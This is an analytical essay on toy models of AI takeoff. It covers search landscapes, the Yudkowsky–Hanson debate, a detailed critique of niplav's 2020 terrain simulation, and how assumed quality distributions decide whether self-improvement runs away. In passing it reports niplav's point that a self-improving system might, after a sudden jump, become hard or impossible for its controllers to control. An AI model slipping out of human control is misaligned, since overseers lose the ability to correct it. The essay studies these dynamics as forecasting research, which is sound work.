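# Toy models of AI takeoff and the real space of algorithms

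## What a takeoff model assumes about the space of algorithms

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The term also covers the speed and smoothness of that change, which are separate. A takeoff could be over in a year without a discontinuity, which is a sudden jump in capability that is large compared with the preceding trend. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the distinction with Mount Everest, whose face is very steep but continuous from one millimetre to the next.

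The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods for building their successors and each improvement helps produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term for anything from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the gains soon taper off. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

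Good's argument leaves open how hard it is to find a better design. Some models represent this difficulty with growth equations for a single level of technology. Others simulate the search. The modeller makes up a set of candidate algorithms, gives each a quality score, and has a simulated AI search the set for better versions of itself.

### A landscape of ten programs

Suppose a programmer has ten numbered versions of a sorting program, each differing from the next by one edit. The speeds below are in millions of items per second, and a zero means the version fails to sort.

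| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The ten versions form a search space in which consecutive numbers are neighbours. Adding each version's speed turns the space into a landscape. The idea of a landscape comes from biology, where Sewall Wright proposed in 1932 that evolution is a local search over possible genotypes, as *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) recounts. Optimization researchers now define a landscape as a set of candidates, a function that gives the quality of each, and a rule for which candidates are neighbours, as in *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025).

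A local peak is a candidate that no neighbour beats. Versions 3 and 8 are local peaks. The simplest search method, hill climbing, keeps moving to the best neighbour until no neighbour is better. Starting from any of versions 1 to 5, it ends at version 3, with speed 5, and from any of versions 6 to 10, it ends at version 8, with speed 9. So half of the starting points lead to a program little more than half as fast as the best one. A searcher at version 3 has to look five places away, past two versions that do not work, to find a faster one.

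### Five choices

Every search-based takeoff model has to specify which candidates exist. Real programs can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them, and a simulation has to cut the set off somewhere. That cutoff limits the best result any searcher can reach. In the example, no searcher gets past a speed of 6 without version 8.

The modeller also decides which candidates are neighbours. If the modeller puts the same ten speeds in ascending order (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9), hill climbing reaches 9 from every version that works. The programs are no better than before, but the landscape is less rugged. Ruggedness is how often a small change to a candidate alters its quality unpredictably, which creates local peaks.

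A takeoff model also assumes how quality is spread over the candidates. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020), which describes a simulation on artificial terrain, calls this the most important decision in the model. If version 8 had a speed of 90 instead of 9, moving from version 3 to version 8 would multiply speed by 18 instead of 1.8.

A fourth decision is how the searcher moves. It might try single edits, sample at random, test everything within some distance, or prove that a whole region holds nothing useful and skip it.

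Finally, a takeoff model needs a link from quality back to search power, because without one there is no self-improvement to model. Sorting speed does not make a program better at designing programs, so this example uses a made-up rule in which each version can examine as many places on either side of itself as its speed. A searcher starting at version 4, with speed 2, examines versions 2 to 6 and moves to version 3. Its speed is now 5, so it can reach version 8, and it moves there. If the reach is instead half the speed, rounded down, the same searcher still moves from version 4 to version 3, but it can then examine only two places on either side, finds nothing better and stays at speed 5. The first run looks like a small takeoff and the second like a stall, even though the landscape is the same.

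The feedback rule is probably the hardest of the five to justify, because skill at a task doesn't always go with skill at improving whatever performs the task. Growth-equation models have a similar weakness. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that conclusions about which kinds of growth are likely can depend mostly on the assumed form of the equation.

### Quality in the space and quality on the path

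Two distributions are easy to confuse in such models. The value distribution is the spread of quality over all candidates. The improvement distribution is the spread of the gains that a given searcher actually finds. *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search* (2020) gives a formal version of part of this difference. For a quality level v, it defines

- p⁺(v) = the share of all candidates that are better than v;
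- pn⁺(v) = the share that are better than v among the neighbours of candidates at level v.

In the sorting example, version 7 has speed 4. Three of the ten versions are faster, so p⁺ is 30%, but one of version 7's two neighbours is faster, so pn⁺ is 50%. At version 3, with speed 5, p⁺ is 20% and pn⁺ is zero. So p⁺, the share of better programs in the whole space, understates the chance of an improvement at version 7 and overstates it at version 3.

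In a large space, random sampling can take far more attempts to find a better program than editing an existing one. Suppose the space contains a trillion programs, of which a thousand work and run faster than the one now in use. Random sampling needs a billion draws on average to find one of the thousand. A programmer starts from the program in use and edits it. If 4 of its 200 one-edit variants work and run faster, trying variants at random takes about 50 attempts. If we then add nine trillion worthless programs to the space, none of them one edit away from a working program, random sampling needs ten billion draws, while the programmer still needs about 50 attempts.

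These figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Most possible programs may well be worthless, but a competent searcher need never try them. A modeller can therefore infer almost nothing about the rate of progress from the share of worthless programs without also specifying a searcher.

Improvements also differ in size. Suppose the four faster variants gain 1%, 1%, 2% and 30%. A searcher that tests all 200 variants and keeps the best gains 30%, while one that accepts the first improvement it finds gains 8.5% on average. Two searchers at the same point of the same landscape can therefore have different improvement distributions. A list of past improvements is also a poor guide to the value distribution, because it includes only what somebody's search happened to reach. A modeller who fills a space by copying the distribution of historical gains has confused the improvement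 distribution with the value distribution.

### Intelligence as hitting small targets

Much of this way of thinking comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large search space of possible futures or designs. For example, a working car is improbable relative to a random draw from the space of designs, since jumbling its parts would almost never produce a vehicle of any kind, but people build working cars routinely.

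His 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* quantifies this by dividing the size of the whole space by the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, then taking the base-two logarithm to get a result in bits. Finding one of the thousand better programs among a trillion counts as about 30 bits. Adding the nine trillion worthless programs raises the figure to about 33, though the programmer did no more work. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the problem space. That seems a fair criticism of the measure as a guide to the speed of search.

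Another commenter asked whether finding the highest of many hills should count for more than climbing a single hill. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to describe the structure of the space relative to one way of searching it, and that the neighbourhood of a problem for a human is unlike the neighbourhood of DNA strands for natural selection. This matters a good deal for takeoff models because it means ruggedness depends partly on the searcher. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, also from 2008, he argues that an insight such as calculus makes a whole range of problems easier at once, so the searcher no longer steps from neighbour to neighbour. He also describes cascades, in which one easy improvement opens the way to another, and argues that a search running at constant effort can therefore produce what looks like a jump in the historical record.

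In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defines greater intelligence as the ability to hit a narrower target with less computation, across a wider range of domains. He distinguishes the number of points searched from the efficiency of the search. He cites a rough estimate that natural selection went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans, whereas engineers examine very few designs and often do better on particular capacities. An AI might fall between the two, less clever than a computer scientist but trying many more changes. He concedes that the narrowness of a target does not correspond directly to most things in the historical record, which makes it difficult to fit such a model to data.

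### The dispute over returns

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a series of blog posts. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention providing a starting point for the next. Yudkowsky held that self-improvement closes a loop that earlier technologies left open. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he predicted that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for explosive growth, with almost no chance of anything in between.

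Five years later, Yudkowsky recast the disagreement as a question about returns on reinvestment. He borrowed the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. If each unit of improvement leads to k further units, a first gain of one unit grows to a total of two at k = 0.5 and ten at k = 0.9. At k = 1.1 the gains keep growing, and the fiftieth is more than a hundred times the first.

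The argument for a fizzle is that most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy improvements run out, so w units of work yield only about log(w) of improvement. Reinvesting that yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence begins 6.908, 6.915, 6.915 and effectively stops growing. Yudkowsky counters that in human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument greatly oversimplified.

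Neither argument establishes its conclusion. The fizzle argument depends on the size of the space determining the rate of improvement, and the trillion-program example shows that it doesn't. The argument from evolution applies natural selection's record of improvement to a searcher with different neighbourhoods and different moves. The evidence Yudkowsky surveys is mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program roughly linear gains in rating, while Intel's exponentially growing investment produced chips whose speed grew even faster. He concludes that no single law of returns covers all the cases.

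Hanson's objection is about what the space contains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes his argument that an explosion inside one small team requires a very powerful set of architectural innovations that nobody has yet discovered and that the team can keep secret. He doubts that such a set exists, because high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and because brains resemble cities and economies, in which a mass of capable detail matters more than the overall plan. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his similar view that innovation in general consists mostly of many little things, with a few bigger ones once in a while. If the space is pictured as a landscape, Hanson expects long slopes of small gains, whereas a local explosion needs a high peak that one searcher can reach well before the others.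 His case also rests on competition between one project and the rest of the world, which a simulation with a single searcher leaves out.

### What a toy model is for

A toy model can test whether an argument works at all. The ten sorting programs show that a searcher whose reach grows with its quality can escape a local peak, and that a slightly weaker feedback rule can leave it stuck there. They cannot show how often either happens in reality. A toy model can also make assumptions explicit, and niplav offers the 2020 simulation partly so that sceptics can dispute and change its details. Such models may still teach little. *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, another model of this kind, reports that the simulation runs but that it is unclear what, if anything, can be learned from it.

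Yudkowsky sets out three steps from informal argument to forecast. Modellers would first write down each position as explicit growth curves, with the historical facts that supposedly rule out the alternatives. They would then put the positions into a common format, so readers can look up which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Finally, they would build a single model space broad enough to contain something like the truth, assign weights to its possibilities, and update those weights using historical evidence. Even then, he expects a few crude yes-or-no answers at most.

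A forecast also needs an observable outcome. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. When he published the framework, he gave about even odds that this would take less than three years if human-level AI arrives by 2100, and he warned that his numbers were not robust. Such forecasts can change a lot when an input changes. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it assumed a smaller speed-up of AI research before that point. Researchers can try to measure that speed-up. The sorting example, by contrast, does not connect a speed of 9 to any real ability, or one step of the search to a number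 of days.

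## A 2020 simulation on artificial terrain, step by step

niplav's simulation makes all five of these choices in a few dozen lines of code. It was written to address one question about takeoff, which is whether an AI that keeps improving itself would go through one or more discontinuities.

The argument behind the simulation starts from a property called optimization power, which includes the ability to search a space quickly and efficiently. Every algorithm has some amount of it, possibly zero, and some have vastly more than others. If that is right, an algorithm with a little optimization power can search part of the space of algorithms, turn itself into the best one it finds, and search again with its new power. If it finds nothing better, it stays as it is. Either way, it acquires more computing resources before searching again. It stops when it has searched the whole space or proved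 that nothing better exists.

niplav concedes that the feedback from intelligence to search power may not hold, and the simulation cannot test it, because the code assumes it. What the simulation can test is whether the explosive growth that seems plausible on a one-dimensional sketch also appears in spaces with more dimensions.

### The grid and the terrain

Each candidate algorithm is a cell in a grid with equal sides. The grid is a line of cells in one dimension, a square in two and a cube in three, and the code allows any number of dimensions, n. A cell in an eight-dimensional grid has eight coordinates and, unless it is on an edge, sixteen neighbours one step away. The coordinates do not correspond to any feature of a program.

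The diamond-square algorithm sets the quality of each cell. It is a method for drawing artificial mountains, which Shaker, Togelius and Nelson describe as classic and widely used in *Fractals, noise and agents with applications to landscapes*. In two dimensions, it begins with a square grid whose side is a power of two plus one and whose four corners have values. The centre gets the average of the corners plus a random amount. The midpoint of each edge then gets the average of the nearest values already in place, plus another random amount. This leaves four smaller squares, and the method repeats on each with smaller random amounts until every cell has a value. The simulation needed high-dimensional landscapes, so the method had to be extended beyond two dimensions, as niplav (2020) explains in *Generalizing the Diamond-Square Algorithm to n Dimensions*.

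For example, suppose a line of five cells has values of 100 and 200 at its ends. The middle cell gets their average, 150, plus a random 30, which makes 180. The two remaining cells get the averages of their neighbours, 140 and 190, plus smaller random amounts of −10 and 15. The finished line is 100, 130, 180, 205, 200. Cells close together have similar values, so a cell near a summit is nearly as good as the summit. Averaging also pulls most values towards the middle of the range.

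### One round of the search

The searcher starts at a random cell. Its intelligence, i, is the value of its cell (or 1, if the value is lower) multiplied by a resource factor, which starts at 1 and grows by 0.1% every round. In each round the searcher makes two moves:

- **Hill climbing.** It takes a single step to its best neighbour, if that is an improvement.
- **Brute force.** It examines every cell in a surrounding cube and moves to the best one. The cube extends i^(2/n) cells in each direction, rounded to a whole number.

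A run lasts 2,048 rounds, over which the resource factor grows to about 7.7. The length of a round depends on how fast resources are assumed to double. If they double every 18 months, as under Moore's law, niplav calculates that a round lasts about 0.78 days, so a run lasts about four and a half years. If they double every 20 years, roughly as gross world product does, a round lasts about ten and a half days and a run about 59 years.

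Background growth can also cause a late jump. The number of cells in the cube grows roughly with the square of intelligence, so a searcher stuck on one peak for the whole run still examines about 60 times as many cells at the end as at the start. Once the cube reaches a higher peak, the searcher moves there in a single round, however far away it is.

### Fourteen runs

niplav ran the simulation once on each of fourteen grids, on a laptop, with settings that put the minimum value at 0 and the maximum at 256. Nine runs showed discontinuities after the first step. Four of them had one, four had two, and one had three. The last column below is calculated from the published code. It gives the intelligence at which a searcher in the middle of the grid can examine the whole of it, apart from an outer layer that the code leaves out.

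| Grid | Cells | Later discontinuities | Intelligence needed to cover the grid from its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,193 | 8,193 | 0 | 64 |
| 16,385 | 16,385 | 0 | 91 |
| 32,769 | 32,769 | 0 | 128 |
| 65,537 | 65,537 | 0 | 181 |
| 1,048,577 | 1,048,577 | 2 | 724 |
| 16,777,217 | 16,777,217 | 1 | 2,896 |
| 4,097² | 16,785,409 | 1, early | 2,048 |
| 65³ | 274,625 | 0 | 177 |
| 129³ | 2,146,689 | 1 | 506 |
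| 257³ | 16,974,593 | 2 | 1,440 |
| 65⁴ | 17,850,625 | 2 | 992 |
| 33⁵ | 39,135,393 | 3 | 946 |
| 17⁶ | 24,137,569 | 1 | 422 |
| 9⁸ | 43,046,721 | 2, early | 150 |

niplav marks the largest three-dimensional run as probably invalid because its side was 255, which is not a power of two plus one. The printed settings list a side of 257, but the cell count beside them is 255³.

niplav concludes, tentatively, that discontinuities are later, larger and more numerous in bigger spaces and in spaces with more dimensions. The effect of size is easy to see. The five runs without a later discontinuity are the five smallest grids, and every grid with more than a million cells had at least one. In the small grids, a searcher needs an intelligence of at most 181 to see everything from the centre, and a good cell supplies that much without any growth in resources. The search is over within a few rounds,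 so nothing is left to find later.

The same calculation may explain the early jumps in eight dimensions. That grid has the most cells, but a searcher at its centre can cover it with an intelligence of only 150. niplav notes that the eight-dimensional run undermines the idea that more dimensions bring late, big jumps. The calculation doesn't explain the early jump in the two-dimensional run, which may just reflect a lucky starting cell.

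The largest jump niplav describes came in the four-dimensional run, where the second discontinuity made the system about 16 times more intelligent. Background growth of 0.1% a round would need about 2,770 rounds to do the same, longer than the whole run. niplav adds that the system then grows much faster than before, and that people who controlled it before the jump might find it much harder or impossible to control afterwards. The growth is faster only in absolute terms, since intelligence still rises by 0.1% a round until the searcher finds another improvement.

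The post gives no numerical threshold for a discontinuity, and the count leaves out the initial climb. That climb can be steep.

### From 11 to 246 in three rounds

The run on the 65 × 65 × 65 grid counts as having no discontinuities. Its first output values are below, with the radius of the search cube calculated from the intelligence at each point.

| Record | Value of the cell | Intelligence | Radius of the next search |
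|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 173.4 | 174.0 | 31 |
| 4 | 246.0 | 247.0 | 39 |
| 5 | 246.0 | 247.2 | 39 |

The value rises by a factor of 21 in three rounds and then stays at 246.0, after which intelligence grows only through the resource factor. niplav suggests that early leaps like this probably come from hill climbing to a local peak. That is unlikely here, because hill climbing in the code moves the searcher one cell per round, while the first brute-force search already covers about a thousand cells.

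By the fourth record the cube is 78 cells wide, wider than the grid. How much of the grid it covers depends on where the searcher stands, because the code cuts the cube off at the edges. From a central position it covers everything except the outer layer, but from a corner only about 22% of the cells. The radius keeps growing with resources, and by about round 720 it reaches 64, which is enough from any position. The run had no later jump, so 246 was in effect the best value available.

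The curve goes flat because the grid has no higher point left to find. The same searcher could have made another jump on a grid with a higher summit farther away, so the flat curve alone doesn't show that returns to self-improvement diminish.

### Dimension and search power

The apparent effect of dimension is harder to interpret, because the search rule changes with the number of dimensions too. A cube that extends r cells in each direction is about 2r cells wide, so in n dimensions it contains about

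(2 × i^(2/n))ⁿ = 2ⁿ × i² cells.

At a given intelligence, each added dimension therefore doubles the number of cells the searcher examines. niplav calls the size of the cube "pretty much arbitrary" and planned to try other sizes. The post describes the size as cubic in intelligence, but the formula makes it quadratic.

The exact numbers in the code differ a little from this formula. The radius is rounded, and the ranges leave out their upper end, so the cube is 2r cells wide and not 2r + 1. For a searcher with an intelligence of 10, far enough from the edges, the code gives these figures:

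| Dimensions | Radius | Cells examined | 2ⁿ × i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,296 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3 | 7,776 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 2 | 4,096 | 6,400 |
| 8 | 2 | 65,536 | 25,600 |

A searcher with an intelligence of 10 examines as many cells in eight dimensions as a searcher would need an intelligence of 181 to examine in one dimension. Comparing the two runs therefore mixes a change in the shape of the space with a very large change in search power.

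Rounding is another problem, because it may cause some of the jumps in the high-dimensional runs. In eight dimensions, the radius stays at 2 until intelligence passes 39, then becomes 3. This raises the number of cells examined from 65,536 to about 1.7 million, a 26-fold increase in one round. In one dimension at the same intelligence, a round of background growth enlarges the search by about 0.2%. Widening the search suddenly can cause a sudden gain even on ordinary terrain.

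The code also never searches the last cell along each dimension. Hill climbing can step onto this outer layer, but the brute-force search in the same round moves the searcher back inside. This hardly matters on a line of eight thousand cells, but on an eight-dimensional grid nine cells wide, the searcher can use only 8⁸ of the 9⁸ cells, which leaves 61% of the space out of reach.

The cleanest comparison is between the four grids with about 17 or 18 million cells, which have one, two, three and four dimensions and had one, one, two and two discontinuities respectively. This fits the claim about dimension, but each grid was run only once, one of the runs is probably invalid, and the search volume doubles with each added dimension. A fairer test would halve the search radius, so that the searcher examines about i² cells whatever the dimension, and would repeat each setting many times. It would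 also need wider grids in high dimensions to reduce the rounding, but these quickly become too big to simulate in full. An eight-dimensional grid with a side of 33 has 1.4 trillion cells.

### The author's own objections

niplav considers the shape of the space the biggest problem. Programs probably form an infinite binary tree, which starts from the empty program and branches at every point, one branch adding a 0 to the program and the other a 1. The simulation uses a finite grid because niplav did not know how to spread intelligence over such a tree or how to search it. Some later models do use trees.

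The difference affects the feedback between intelligence and reach. Deep in a binary tree, 3 × 2ʳ − 2 programs lie within r steps of any given program, so a searcher that can examine 100 programs reaches 5 steps, and one that can examine 10,000 reaches 11. On a line, the same hundredfold increase multiplies the reach by a hundred. A tree would therefore make distant peaks much harder to reach by brute force. But a tree is not obviously the right geometry either. Two long programs that differ only in their first digit are as far apart in the tree as two programs of that length can be, even though a single edit would turn one into the other.

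Another problem is that diamond-square terrain gives cells values that are close together and rarely zero, whereas niplav expects most algorithms to have no intelligence and very few to be extremely intelligent. The narrow range of values also conflicts with the premise that some algorithms are vastly better than others. One proposed fix, which would allow much bigger jumps, is to draw the random amounts from a lognormal distribution, where a few values are far larger than the rest. Another is to lower all the values and replace the negative ones with zero.

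niplav also objects that the search is wasteful. A real AI might prove that large regions contain nothing useful and skip them, and it would at least remember where it had looked. In the 65³ run, the searcher examines the same 262,144 cells in each of the last 1,300 rounds or so. And since the cube normally includes the neighbouring cells, hill climbing adds almost nothing.

Finally, there are few runs, and the search spaces are small. The largest grid has about 43 million cells, and each combination of settings has only one terrain and one starting point. Generating a terrain takes much longer than searching it, so trying several starting points on the same terrain would have added relatively little time. This would have shown how much of each result was due to luck in the starting point, though not how much was due to luck in the terrain. The post calls its conclusions "very haphazard".

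### What happened to the model afterwards

In a later reply to a comment, niplav no longer endorsed the post "that much anymore" and had hoped that people would forget it or that a major rewrite could replace it. niplav also called for many more samples and proper statistics, and repeated that the values are too close to a bell curve and that a tree would be better than a grid. The version on niplav's own site, last modified in June 2022, has the confidence label "highly unlikely".

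niplav gave up on the model but not on fast takeoff. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) gives an 80% probability that the ceiling for cognitive algorithms is very far above human level, and 40% that AI systems could potentially move towards it within days. The essay links to the simulation as an attempt to model recursive self-improvement, but bases its case on other grounds, such as the limits of biological brains and surprising discoveries in algorithm design. One of its arguments is hard to reconcile with diamond-square terrain. niplav argues that a 99%-finished implementation of an algorithm usually gives none of the benefit because it doesn't work, whereas on the artificial terrain, the cell next to a summit gives nearly all of it.

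One commenter on the original post asked why resources should grow as slowly as the world economy, when companies often expand much faster. niplav agreed that growth could be higher and pointed out that the rounds have no units. Faster growth per round would still widen the search sooner, so the late jumps would come earlier.

Another commenter found the growth curves unintuitive and guessed that dimension matters more than the number of cells. The 65³ run is evidence against this, since it had no later discontinuity, while a one-dimensional grid with four times as many cells had two. The same commenter asked why the line of 65,537 cells peaked lower than some shorter lines. The most likely reason is chance, because each grid has its own random terrain. A searcher whose cell is worth more than about 33 can examine that entire line before the run ends, so its highest point was probably low.

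In a longer comment, one reader questioned whether unlimited intelligence would be very useful. Poor hands limit what a robot can do, however clever it is, and a face-recognition system cannot pick one person out of seven billion if the image lacks the information. If an existing approximation is already 80% as good as the best possible answer, a perfect one adds only the remaining 20%. The commenter also warned that a search can optimize the wrong thing, as when image classifiers improve on the ImageNet test without becoming equally good at recognizing objects in the world. These objections concern what the numbers in the cells represent, which the simulation, like the sorting example, leaves open.

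niplav invites sceptics to change the model, and the search rule is a good place to start. If the exponent is 1/n instead of 2/n, the number of cells examined grows in proportion to intelligence rather than to its square. In the 65³ grid, a searcher with an intelligence of 247 has a search radius of 6 instead of 39, and its cube contains 1,728 cells, or 0.6% of the grid. Even after all 2,048 rounds of background growth, a searcher that stayed at 246 would examine only about 5%. It could easily spend the whole run on a minor peak, or make a late jump that the original searcher didn't need to make. The post offers no evidence for either exponent.

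## How the distribution of algorithm quality decides the result

niplav's terrain gave the searcher only one kind of value distribution, in which values lie close together and stop at a fixed maximum. A calculation on paper shows how much depends on that choice. It leaves out the grid and the neighbours. The searcher picks programs at random from the whole space, tests them and keeps the best, so its progress depends only on how many programs it tests and how their quality varies. The calculation is illustrative, and none of its distributions comes from measurements of real programs.

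### The best of many random tries

Suppose a town has K days of temperature records and no climate trend. Any day is as likely as any other to be the hottest, so the chance that tomorrow sets a record is about 1 in K. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, uses this example to explain a theorem about the best of K independent draws. Write F̄(z) for the share of the space with quality z or higher. For large K, the best draw typically lies where

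F̄(z) = 1/K,

which is the level that one program in K reaches. The actual best is higher than this about 63% of the time. The rule holds for any continuous distribution, including one with a maximum. Five distributions cover most of what a modeller might assume:

- **Bounded.** Every value between 0 and 10 is equally likely, and nothing is better than 10.
- **Normal.** Values follow a bell curve, here with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Values far from the average are extremely rare.
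- **Exponential.** Each extra point of quality divides the share of better programs by the same factor, which is about 2.7 if the mean is 1.
- **Lognormal.** The logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, so programs differ by factors and not by amounts. The log-mean is 0 here, and the spread s is the standard deviation of the logarithm.
- **Pareto.** Each doubling of quality divides the share of better programs by the same factor, 2^a. The number a is the tail index, and the lowest quality is 1.

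The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A smaller index makes the tail heavier.

| Distribution | Typical best of K draws | K = 100 | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 10 × (1 − 1/K) | 9.9 | 9.999 | 9.99999 |
| Normal | about √(2 ln K) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln K | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
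| Lognormal, s = 1 | about e^(s√(2 ln K)) | 10.2 | 41 | 116 |
| Lognormal, s = 2 | about e^(s√(2 ln K)) | 105 | 1,700 | 13,450 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | K^(1/a) | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | K^(1/a) | 21.5 | 464 | 10,000 |

The formulas marked "about" are leading-order approximations, which are too high at these values of K. For 100 draws from a normal distribution, the formula gives 3.0 instead of 2.3. The numbers in the table come from solving F̄(z) = 1/K directly.

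Going from a hundred draws to a million roughly doubles the best value from a normal distribution and triples the best from an exponential one. For a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, the same increase multiplies the best value by 464.

### Closing the loop

To turn this into a takeoff model, let the searcher's intelligence I be the quality of its current program, and let the searcher test I² new programs each round. That number comes from the 2020 search rule without its dimension factor. The searcher switches to the best program in the batch if it is better than the current one.

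When algorithm quality follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the best of I² draws is typically I^(2/a). Each round therefore multiplies the logarithm of intelligence by 2/a, and growth runs away only if a is below 2. With a = 1.5, a searcher that starts at I = 10 tests 100 programs and reaches about 21.5, then tests about 460 and reaches about 60. With a = 3, the best of the first 100 is typically 4.6, so the searcher finds no improvement and stays at 10.

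A lognormal space never gives a permanent runaway under this rule. By the leading-order formula, the logarithm of the best draw is 2s√(ln I), which exceeds ln I only while ln I is below 4s². The best draw therefore typically stops beating the current program when I is near e^(4s²), which is about 55 for s = 1 and 8.9 million for s = 2. Solving F̄(z) = 1/K directly gives smaller values, about 11 and 1.8 million. By either method, raising s from 1 to 2 raises the limit about 160,000-fold.

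If algorithm quality is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the searcher stalls immediately because the best of 100 draws is only 4.6. With a mean of 10, the searcher climbs from 10 to about 90 before stalling.

The runs below all start at 10 and use the direct solution. The third column uses the same Pareto distribution as the second, except that no program is better than 1,000.

| Round | Pareto, a = 1.5 | Pareto, a = 1.5, maximum 1,000 | Lognormal, s = 2 | Pareto, a = 3 |
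|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 105 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 59 | 1,780 | 10 |
| 3 | 235 | 215 | 21,200 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,450 | 707 | 125,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 16,400 | 960 | 384,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 416,000 | 978 | 748,000 | 10 |
| 7 | 31 million | 979 | 1.1 million | 10 |

The lognormal searcher, which eventually stalls, stays ahead of the runaway Pareto searcher for six rounds. The two searchers with an index of 1.5 are hard to tell apart for three rounds, although one of them soon reaches a ceiling. The tail of the distribution determines whether growth can continue forever, but it poorly predicts the first few rounds, which may be all that matter in practice. A lognormal space whose limit lies far beyond human ability would still produce a takeoff.

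These are typical values, and single runs vary a lot. In the Pareto space with an index of 1.5, the best of the first 100 programs falls between 12 and 96 in 80% of runs, so a lucky searcher can gain more in one round than a typical searcher gains in two.

### What further batches add

The calculation gives the searcher one new batch per round and assumes that the search ends if a typical batch contains no improvement, but a real searcher would try again. With a = 3 and I = 10, one program in a thousand is better than the current one, so a batch of 100 contains an improvement about one time in ten. *Innovation as a search process*, a short derivation of a growth model that the economist Samuel Kortum developed, shows that a Pareto draw is less likely to beat the current technology as the technology improves. The average gain from a successful draw, however, stays at 1/(a − 1) of the current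 level, which is 50% for a = 3.

Together, the two give the searcher an average gain of about half a point per round, whatever its level. It would progress steadily from 10 to about 60 in a hundred rounds, but not explosively. With an index between 2 and 3, the gain per round grows with intelligence, but the percentage growth rate still declines. With an index of exactly 2, repeated batches produce exponential growth.

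In thinner-tailed spaces, the wait for an improvement soon becomes impractically long. In the lognormal space with s = 1, a searcher at 100 waits about 49 rounds, and a searcher at 1,000 waits about 400,000. In the Pareto space with a = 3, the corresponding waits are 100 and 1,000 rounds.

### The unit of quality matters too

Suppose the running times of a set of programs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 second. Once a search finds a program that takes a hundredth of a second, further search can save at most another hundredth. If the same programs are measured by speed, a tenth of them exceed 10 runs per second and a hundredth exceed 100, so their speeds follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1. A modeller who sets intelligence equal to speed therefore gets a runaway from the same programs.

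*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) describes a related search model by Muth, in which a producer tries a new method at each attempt and keeps it if it costs less. Costs fall as a power law if the share of methods within a small distance of the lowest possible cost is proportional to a power of that distance. A bounded space can therefore look like one with steady returns, at least while the searcher is far from the limit. Jones uses a similar change of variable, in which an exponential distribution for the logarithm of quality gives a Pareto distribution for quality itself.

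A takeoff model should measure an algorithm's quality in a unit that can be converted into the amount of search the algorithm can do. Speed is a reasonable choice if a program that runs twice as fast can test twice as many candidates. Exam scores are probably unsuitable because nobody knows how many more candidates a program could test if it scored ten points higher.

### Ideas as draws

Economists worked out much of this mathematics to explain a puzzle. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, noted that research employment had risen sharply over forty years while patenting stayed roughly constant and productivity growth did not speed up. In his model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and each industry uses the best one found so far. Breakthroughs become harder to find as the best technique improves, so a growing workforce can produce a constant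 flow of patents. If technique quality follows a Pareto distribution, productivity growth is proportional to growth in the stock of past research.

In an earlier version of the model, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, Kortum (1994) explains where the Pareto assumption comes from. Kortum argues that if patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows by a constant percentage, the average patent must raise productivity by a constant percentage. That requirement leads to the Pareto family. Kortum infers the value distribution from the pace of progress rather than observing a heavy tail directly, and assumes that researchers draw independently from a distribution that never changes.

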